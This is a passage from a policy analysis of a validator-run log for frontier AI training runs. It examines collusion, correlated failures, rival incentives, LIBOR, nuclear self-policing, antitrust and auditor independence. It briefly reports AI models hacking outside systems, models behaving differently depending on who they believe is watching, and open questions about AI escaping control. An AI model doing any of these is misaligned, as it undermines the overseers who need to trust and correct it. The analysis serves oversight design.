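A 2022 theft from Ronin, a blockchain that Sky Mavis ran for its game Axie Infinity, shows how misleading a count of validator seats can be. The bridge that moved money between Ronin and Ethereum released funds when five of Ronin's nine validators had signed. Sky Mavis controlled four, one short of the number needed. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, which Sky Mavis described as a third party although it was connected with the game.

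Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, explains how an attacker could obtain the fifth signature. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked Axie DAO for help. The DAO authorised the company to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain five signatures, and on 23 March 2022 thieves used them to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

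Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. It learned of the theft six days later, and only because a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. A false entry in a training log wouldn't leave any customer short of money, so it could easily go unnoticed for much longer.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice of the theft, says the company had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the chain. The company then raised it to eight of nine, which made forgery much harder but let two lagging validators hold up every withdrawal. In the notice, the company also called the small number of validators the root cause. It later planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually more than 100.

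That diagnosis seems incomplete, because the result would be the same if one company could sign for 11 of 21 validators under a majority rule. The organisers of a training log would need to know who can make each key sign, including under temporary arrangements, and to check again periodically. If F managed the servers of A, B and G and could use their keys, F would have four votes.

### Validators that fail together

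Honest organisations with separate owners can still fail at the same moment, if they rely on the same supplier or make the same mistake.

Validators run by different people can still depend on the same cloud host. Ekparinya and colleagues examined POA Core, a public proof-of-authority network whose validators seemed well separated, since each was an individual US resident with a valid notary's licence. The researchers combined the network's public dashboard with their own measurements to infer which data centres the validators used, and these included Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. They estimated that a dishonest validator could get conflicting transactions accepted by delaying messages between Amazon's cloud and the rest of the network for 30 seconds. QBFT would withstand such a delay, but no protocol makes progress without enough working validators. If F hosts A, B and G as well as itself,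 an outage at F takes four of the seven validators offline and the log stops.

POA Core's validators also all got their initial keys from one person, the network's founder, who generated them under the title "Master of Ceremony". If a training log began this way, every validator would have to replace its key before the first entry, or the organiser could sign for all of them.

Shared software is harder to avoid. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) notes that consensus protocols treat faults as independent, although restarts, software rollouts and routine updates often affect many machines at once. If all seven validators install the same faulty release of Besu on the same day, the protocol's tolerance of two faulty validators gives no protection. Castro and Liskov proposed having different teams write different versions, an approach called N-version programming, but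 it is less effective than it sounds. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would happen by chance.

AI coding agents make it easy to produce many versions, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with them in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 cases, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

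Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove the overlap. Most faulty programs made errors on two of the specification's 15 geometric conditions, typically by computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Diversity still helped a good deal. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Within each of the three languages, two or more programs also failed together on 419 inputs. Many programs presumably shared these mistakes, and voting could not remove them.

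Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They tested programs from 12 models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allowed. That is discouraging for validator software, where the flaws that matter may appear only under unusual conditions.

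Both experiments used small, self-contained tasks, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the overlap between models might shrink. The choice of model also matters for a training log because three of the five agent systems in the missile-defence experiment were products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An outsider that relies on one of these to write and maintain its validator software depends on a developer for part of its infrastructure, so it is no longer strictly an outsider.

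Validators might also use AI to judge the entries. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that validators whose language models belong to the same family may all make the same error, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) adds that using different providers or prompts does not prove independence. Even quite different models can fail together if they work from the same bad data, according to *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*. If all seven validators had an AI check A's entry against chip records supplied by A, the seven approvals would depend on a single source.

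### Voting the auditor out

So far the list of validators has stayed fixed, but whoever controls the list can undo any allocation of seats. If G is the only outsider, any four of the developers can vote G out without a reason, even if G has been honest.

Having three outsiders is not much safer under the default rule. A to D have the four votes needed to expel H, after which they can finalise entries alone. They could get the same result by admitting two friendly newcomers, which would give them six of the nine seats, enough for a quorum. Admitting two more cloud companies would probably attract less criticism than expelling an auditor, and might look like a step towards broader membership.

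It could also happen quickly. With the five-second blocks in Besu's sample configuration, A to D could each propose a block containing their vote within about half a minute. A block needs five signatures, so the three outsiders could stop this by refusing to sign any block containing a vote against them. But their software would sign such blocks automatically, so they would have to change the software beforehand and accept that the log might stall.

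A smart contract that requires six votes for any change of membership prevents this, but the operators can still override the contract without a vote. Hyperledger Besu's *Add and remove validators without voting* describes an emergency procedure for networks that have lost too many validators to hold a vote. The operators write a new list of validators into a configuration file, choose the block at which it takes effect and restart their machines.

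Suppose A to D use it to install a list with only their own names. Three signatures are now enough on their machines, and they keep adding entries. The outsiders' machines still have the old list, so they reject the new blocks. Their copy stops growing because three validators cannot reach a quorum of five. Readers will see one log or the other depending on which list they use, and anyone who kept the old list will notice the change at once.

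According to the manual, this procedure is specific to Besu, and a network running a mixture of programs cannot use it to change validators. A mixture would therefore help against both shared bugs and this kind of takeover, although developers could still modify the software. No program can stop a majority from leaving to start its own log, so the outsiders' seats are secure only if regulators and other readers refuse to recognise a validator list that the outsiders have not approved.

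### Operators and regulators on one nuclear ledger

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for putting overseers on the same ledger as the operators they oversee. Safeguards are the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and they rely heavily on accounts that power plants and other operators submit. SLAFKA is a prototype ledger for these accounts, built by Finland's nuclear regulator STUK, the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. They demonstrated it in Helsinki on 10 March 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* (2020).

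SLAFKA had six participants, all with fictional names. Three represented operators (two nuclear power companies and an underground repository for spent fuel) and three represented regulators (one national, one regional and one international). Operators recorded movements and changes of material, and could see only material that they held or were about to receive. Regulators could see every operator's inventory, though the international regulator could not see the most detailed locations.

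The project tested whether such a ledger could handle the routine work of nuclear accounting, such as recording shipments and receipts, tracking changes in fuel and producing the required reports. The Stimson Center's full report concludes that it could do so within the confidentiality rules. Regulators could see changes as operators entered them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report.

Regulators held three of the six seats, a much better ratio than one auditor among seven, but this would still fall short under the quorum conditions. With a quorum of four, six validators can tolerate one dishonest member. Three colluding operators could not finalise an entry alone, but they could get conflicting records signed with one regulator's signature on each.

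SLAFKA did not test even this much protection, because it had no rule requiring other participants to approve a transaction. The SLAFKA report calls this a significant gap and acknowledges that a participant could in theory approve its own invalid transaction. The designers left the rule out partly because nobody had yet worked out what it should be. SLAFKA is good evidence that operators and regulators can share a ledger without exposing everyone's data, but it is no evidence that regulators with seats can restrain operators.

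The regulators' main protection was inspection outside the ledger. STUK carries out about 40 inspections a year, and according to the report, inspectors would continue to visit facilities and compare the material there with the records, because a blockchain does not correct false data. SLAFKA showed which records an inspector had checked by using a "verified" mark on each batch of material. Only a regulator could set the mark, and any later transaction involving the batch removed it. A training log could do the same, showing A's entry as recorded, with its five signatures, but unverified until an outsider had examined the run.

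## Whether competing developers would check one another

Supporters of a developer-run log could reasonably argue that counting every developer as a possible colluder is too cautious, because AI developers compete for customers, staff and chips. If each developer watched the others for false entries, five developer seats would provide five separate checks, and the log might need few outside validators.

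The case for relying on rivalry has four premises:

- Rivals can tell when an entry is false.
- A rival that exposes a false entry gains from doing so.
- It need not fear retaliation.
- Exposure costs the cheat its reputation, which is the stake in proof of authority.

B, C, D and E train models similar to A's on similar chips, so they know better than most regulators how much compute a given result should take. People also move between developers and take their knowledge with them. Jacob Coxon, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public attack on both companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). And a company that caught A lying about a training run could use that against A with its customers and the government.

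### What a rival can see

A has good commercial reasons not to show its rivals how it trains models. It might therefore submit only a commitment, a hash that conceals the entry's content. B to E could check A's signature and the format, but they would approve the entry without knowing that it said "50 days".

Developers do sometimes publish sensitive figures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of how well its models predict text, acknowledging that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own figures but said that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

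As a compromise, A could publish the length of the run and the total compute, and commit to the rest. Rivals might then become suspicious if A's model was much better than the declared 8.6 × 10^25 operations would normally produce. But the true total, 1.8 times the declared one, is still within the error of an outside estimate. A could also credit a more efficient training method, which it would have good reason not to describe. That explanation would be plausible. Mowshowitz quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

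An engineer who had left developer A for developer B could tell B whether an entry in A's log was false. But B would then have to explain how it knew, and A could sue B for taking trade secrets. Rivals would probably suspect false entries more often than they could prove them.

### Why a rival might keep quiet

Suppose B does have usable proof. If B exposes A, then C, D and E also benefit, since A is their competitor too, but B alone does the work and takes the risk. B may also be one of the five validators that signed the entry, in which case it would have to admit that its own signature had meant very little.

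B may also prefer a log that nobody checks closely. Underreporting a run's compute to keep it below 10^26 operations lets a developer avoid the duties that come with a frontier model, and B may want to do this next year. B may already have done it, and A may know, in which case each company holds evidence against the other.

A small repeated game shows how strong this mutual restraint can be. Suppose that as long as B keeps quiet about A, the others keep quiet about B, and lax recording is worth 1 to B in every period. A period might be the time between two large training runs. Exposing A brings B 5 once, and after that the others retaliate and B gets nothing more. B values each period at 0.9 times the one before it. The two choices are then worth

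silence: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

exposure: 5

B keeps quiet, although the payoff from exposing A is five times the payoff from one period of silence. With these payoffs, B does better by keeping quiet whenever the discount factor is above 0.8.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on B expecting the arrangement to last. If only T periods remain, silence is worth (1 − 0.9^T) / (1 − 0.9):

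| Periods remaining | Value of silence | Value of exposure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 | Exposure |
| 3 | 2.7 | 5 | Exposure |
| 6 | 4.7 | 5 | Exposure |
| 7 | 5.2 | 5 | Silence |
| No end in sight | 10.0 | 5 | Silence |

The table assumes that B decides only once. If B could wait, it would do best to stay silent until the last period and then expose A. But A can make the same calculation about B. If only the first to expose the other gains anything, each has a reason to act first, so a known end date could lead one of them to do so much earlier than the table suggests.

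A decisive lead has a similar effect. Suppose A's hidden run will give it an unbeatable lead within one period. B then has no later periods to protect, so silence is worth 1 to B and exposure is still worth 5. Frontier developers may well see their situation this way. But the prospect of such a lead also makes A more willing to cheat, because a company that expects to win outright has less use for its reputation afterwards.

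Secrets shared by several companies are also less stable than secrets between two, provided that the companies decide separately whether to talk. Suppose C, D, E and F all have the same proof, and each has a 3% chance of talking in any period. If any of them talks first, B gets nothing. The chance that all four keep quiet for a period is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Silence is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.885), or about 4.9, and B does slightly better by talking first.

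All this assumes that B has something to hide. A developer whose own entries are accurate gains nothing from lax recording and can't be blackmailed with its own log entries, so it should take the 5. The rivalry argument is strongest when at least one well-informed rival has a clean record. But that rival's refusal to sign would not be enough to keep the entry out of the log, so it would have to make its objection public.

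Reputation deters A only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the damage has to be more than ten times what A gets from the false entry. The size of that damage is hard to judge, but some evidence is discouraging. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion that same week, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The valuation might have been higher without the scandals, but investors were evidently still interested.

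### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was close to a full-scale test of the rivalry argument. It was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it, from home loans to interest-rate derivatives (contracts whose value depends on an interest rate). Each working day, a fixed panel of banks stated the rate at which they believed they could borrow just before 11 a.m. The British Bankers' Association, their trade body, ran the process and published every submission with the bank's name.

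The panel was much like a list of validators. Its members were known, competed with one another, had reputations to lose, and could read each other's submissions the same day.

The calculation also had a defence against a dishonest minority. In 2008 the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the calculation discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. This limited one bank's influence but did not eliminate it. Suppose the 16 submissions run from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The middle eight run from 3.05% to 3.12% and average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, its submission is discarded, but the middle eight now run from 3.04% to 3.11% and average 3.075%. On a three-month $10 billion contract, that difference of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000.

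Trimming gives no protection when every bank errs in the same direction. If all 16 banks submit rates 0.10 percentage points too low, LIBOR is 0.10 points too low and no submission stands out.

The official findings describe both kinds of manipulation. In June 2012 the UK's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million after finding that the bank's derivatives traders had repeatedly asked the staff who made its submissions for higher or lower figures to suit their trading positions, and that the staff had often obliged. It also found that Barclays had lowered its submissions during the financial crisis because managers worried that high ones would make the bank look weak. In December 2012 the authority fined UBS £160 million over at least 2,000 documented requests. UBS traders had also worked through brokers and with staff at competing panel banks.

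Barclays staff believed that other banks were submitting unrealistically low Libor rates, and they complained privately to officials. But Barclays also lowered its own submissions to stay near the rest. In April 2008 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was not posting an honest rate, according to a transcript that the New York Fed released in 2012. The Wall Street Journal publicly questioned the figures the same month. By then, no panel bank had published evidence against a named competitor.

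Banks became more forthcoming once authorities rewarded disclosure. When the European Commission fined a group of banks €1.71 billion in December 2013, UBS avoided about €2.5 billion in fines by revealing the yen cartels, and Barclays avoided about €690 million by revealing the euro one. In the game's terms, this made exposure worth much more than silence. The reward came from an enforcer outside the panel, and only after investigations had begun.

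In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the criminal convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays. English juries had convicted Hayes in 2015 and Palombo in 2019. Palombo's case concerned Euribor, the euro equivalent of Libor. The trial judges had told the juries that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading interests could not be a genuine answer. The Supreme Court held that whether a submission was genuine was a question of fact for the juries to decide. It also held that there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted. The Serious Fraud Office decided not to seek a retrial.

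The ruling cleared the two men, but it did not overturn the regulators' findings against the banks or make false submissions lawful. It is relevant to a training log because it shows that people can dispute whether an estimate was honest. Several borrowing rates may be defensible, and somebody may choose the most convenient one. Developer A could make the same argument for recording 22% utilisation instead of 40%, if the rules asked only for its best judgement. It would have a much harder time defending a record of 50 days for a 90-day run, as long as the rules defined when a run starts and ends.

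The log has an advantage over LIBOR because its entries concern whether chips ran, which is a matter of fact, while LIBOR relied on banks' answers to a hypothetical question. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR in most markets with rates calculated from actual transactions, and a log could similarly rely on measured chip use instead of declarations. An earlier reform, in 2013, delayed the publication of each bank's submissions by three months, partly because banks had distorted figures that they knew would be made public immediately. Letting rivals see more log entries might help them catch A, but it could also give A more reason to falsify an entry.

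### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-policing seems to have worked much better among American nuclear power companies. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every US nuclear plant operator belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant roughly every two years. They watch people at work, interview them and rate the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives learn each other's ratings at an annual meeting.

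The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it a considerable success. The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down all of them. US plants ran at under 60% of capacity in 1980 and at about 90% in the 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also became stricter after the accident.

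INPO differed from a developer-run log in three ways. Its teams visited the plants, so they did not have to rely on operators' records. The industry's mutual insurer considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the company that ran it, and the company's top executives soon left.

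The companies also had little reason to hide things from one another. Most were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by showing a colleague from Georgia how it ran a reactor. In 2011, the US commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies' fear of disclosing proprietary information to competitors might make the nuclear model harder to copy. AI developers have the same problem, probably more severely.

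Developers' sense of shared danger may be growing, because one developer's disaster could bring strict regulation on all of them. That could lead them to police each other, as it did the nuclear companies. It could equally lead them to keep quiet about a false log entry, since a scandal at one developer would hurt the others too. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor lid. Reviews by INPO and the regulator had missed it.

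### The accord and the proposed limits

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies very little on rivalry. According to Basu, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. They happen to resemble seats A to F in the example, with five developers and a major supplier. The signatories committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* sets out:

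1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In all four layers, each company deals with its own staff, auditor and directors, and none has to show records to a competitor. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice, and they could use those meetings to set up a joint log. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Its one page refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

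Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already proposed something closer to INPO's inspections. Outside evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops at each developer, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that these evaluators will monitor several figures, including how it allocates its compute. An evaluator with that access at A would have a fair chance of noticing 50,000 chips running for 40 days with no log entry to explain them.

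OpenAI's proposal of 30 November goes further, because it would bind the developers to common limits. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

One suggested measure is perplexity, where lower is better. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 7.4 equally likely tokens.

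In a response on 4 December, Kaplan welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as assistants. A limit on loss alone would therefore leave that stage unrestricted.

A log could record perplexity figures as easily as chip-hours, and a developer could falsify them just as easily. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the OpenAI post does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

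Binding limits would change the developers' incentives, though. At present, A's false entry does B little direct harm. If B had stopped training at an agreed limit while A secretly went past it, B would fall further behind every week. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and a company that has made such a sacrifice has a strong reason to scrutinize its rivals. A false entry would also benefit A more. Shared limits would therefore strengthen the incentives both to cheat and to expose cheating, and which was stronger would depend on how much rivals could see.

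### What rivals may lawfully tell one another

Antitrust law restricts what competing developers may see of one another's training runs. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Courts usually judge information sharing under the rule of reason, but it can also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

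On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, which they say reduces the value of paid subscriptions, but not to a company slowing down on its own.

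Someone could make that complaint even if no one shared chip records, but a log could make such an agreement easier to keep. When companies agree to restrict output, each can gain by secretly producing more. A log that shows every member's training runs would solve that problem. If B can see enough to catch A's false entry, it can also catch A breaking a promise to train less. A plaintiff could argue that the log's real purpose was to enforce such a promise, especially if the members had recently discussed a slowdown.

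The entries would also be commercially useful. Rivals who saw that A had just spent 108 million chip-hours on one model would expect a release and could time their own products and prices accordingly. Sharing information about planned runs would be even riskier. If the developers jointly expelled a competitor or refused its entries, it might sue over a group boycott if customers or regulators expected companies to be in the log.

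A safety purpose would not necessarily protect the log from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that competitive bidding among engineers endangered the public. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that courts might not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

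Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, are more sympathetic to cooperation and discuss a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

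A shared record of past training runs is much more modest than an agreement to slow down, and it may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The organisers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Private parties could still sue, however, and subscribers brought the September case.

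There is currently little general guidance on collaboration among competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). An older policy for health care, which many other industries also followed until the agencies withdrew it in 2023, gives an idea of what enforcers once considered safe. A third party had to collect the data, and competitors could see only data that was more than three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%, and it had to be impossible to work out what any one company had contributed.

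A log that followed those rules could show the combined chip-hours of developers A to E, three months late, if no developer accounted for more than a quarter of the total. It would be fairly safe under antitrust law but almost useless for checking A, since B would never see A's entry. The organisers could instead give the full entries to an outsider under a duty of confidentiality and tell the other developers only whether the outsider had confirmed them. That would protect trade secrets and competition, but A's rivals would no longer be doing the checking.

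## Validators who are paid by the developers

If B to E can't see the details of A's entries, someone else has to check them. Most organisations that know enough to do this already sell something to the developers or get something from them. In the example log, F rents them chips and G audits them, and either could lose business by refusing to sign a false entry.

### Four kinds of contractor

The table shows the position of four possible seat-holders when A submits its 50-day entry.

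| Contractor | What it can see | What it may lose by refusing to sign | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor that A hires | The records and staff that its contract covers | A's fees, and perhaps other developers' | A |
| Evaluator to which A gives access or computing credits | The model, and whatever internal information A shares | The access and credits, and any research that needs them | A, by inviting a different evaluator |
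| Cloud company that rents chips to A | Which chips A rented, and for how long | A's custom | A, if it can find enough chips elsewhere |
| Firm that runs A's validator software | Entries and validators' messages, but nothing about the chips | The service contract | A |

The cloud company, F, has the best evidence because it billed A for 90 days. It also has the most to lose, since A's run was worth $216 million to F at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The contract probably obliges F to keep its customers' usage confidential, so F might be able to withhold its signature but not explain why. F has some bargaining power until the contract runs out, because A would struggle to find another 50,000 chips at short notice.

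An auditor sees much less unless A cooperates. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes developers bringing in outside assessors at the times, and at the depth of review, most likely to give useful results. If A invites G for one week after the run, G may find only tidy records of 50 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that can withstand deception. Only the upper levels would help much here, because A is falsifying its records.

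An evaluator usually tests the finished model, whose abilities are poor evidence of whether training took 50 days or 90. The software firm knows the least about the training run, and a seat for it would in practice be a second vote for A.

How much pressure an auditor is under depends on how many other clients it has. Suppose G loses A's fees if it refuses to sign, and loses all its clients if it signs and the truth comes out. Refusing then costs G the share of its income that comes from A, while signing costs it everything, multiplied by the chance of exposure. G does better to refuse only if

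chance of exposure > A's share of G's income

If five developers are equal clients of auditor G, G gains by refusing developer A only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If A provides half of G's income, the chance has to be above 50%. If the other developers would also drop G for refusing A, G can't gain by refusing, however likely exposure is.

How easily a developer's fees can corrupt a validating firm depends on how much they matter to the people who decide whether to sign, even if they are a small share of the firm's revenue. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Andersen still approved accounts that Enron later had to restate, and the firm collapsed in 2002. Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the audit than to the firm as a whole.

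### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

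But plants that kept this arrangement during the study reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, so auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The sample consisted of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned plants at random, and 240 of them stayed under the old rules as a control group. For the other 233, four things changed:

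1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, typically about ten days later and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

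Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some control plants, without telling the auditors that they might. Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The auditors were especially inaccurate on airborne particles, reporting 7% of control plants over the limit when the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the colleges' readings.

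Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The effect remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firm's work in both groups, so it was not simply the result of better auditors moving to the reformed plants. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, had reduced pollution the most.

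The reform did not end false reporting. Among the reformed plants, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. The reform also didn't increase participation, and over a quarter of the plants in each group filed no audit in the first year.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even if somebody repeats its readings, because leniency attracts clients.

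### What carries over to AI

A's false entry of 8.6 × 10^25 operations closely resembles a false reading in Gujarat. It is 86% of the Californian threshold, within the band where the Gujarat auditors' readings clustered. But detecting such a cluster takes hundreds of readings, and a handful of developers with a few large runs a year will not produce that many entries.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms did audits in the first year, but AI has far fewer auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three organisations it already works with, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and says it is in early discussions with several others. If A's auditor were drawn at random from a pool of three, each firm would have a one-in-three chance of auditing the next run, and a reputation for leniency would still be worth having.

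The pool may not grow quickly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Measurements in Gujarat were easy to repeat because the chimney was still there ten days later. A training run can't be measured again after it ends, and repeating A's would take another 108 million chip-hours. Cotra (2026) describes a further problem with safety evaluations in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree without either having cheated.

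The log is easier to check than a safety evaluation. A standard claim in it, such as "The run lasted 50 days", is either true or false, and a second auditor could easily test it against F's invoices.

Surprise inspections are harder to arrange for models than for factories. Gujarat's auditors made appointments, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, but the colleges came unannounced. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they believe they are talking to, though the effects were small on average. The difference matters for tests of a model's behaviour but not for a count of chip-hours.

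Gujarat's regulator could also punish the plants. In the year before the study, about 10% of the sampled plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. Without a threat like that, accurate audits might not have reduced pollution.

### METR's money and access

METR, which evaluates AI models, is harder to classify than an ordinary contractor. It is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees, but companies do give it "significant free tokens" to run their models. METR's *Updates* lists commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026.

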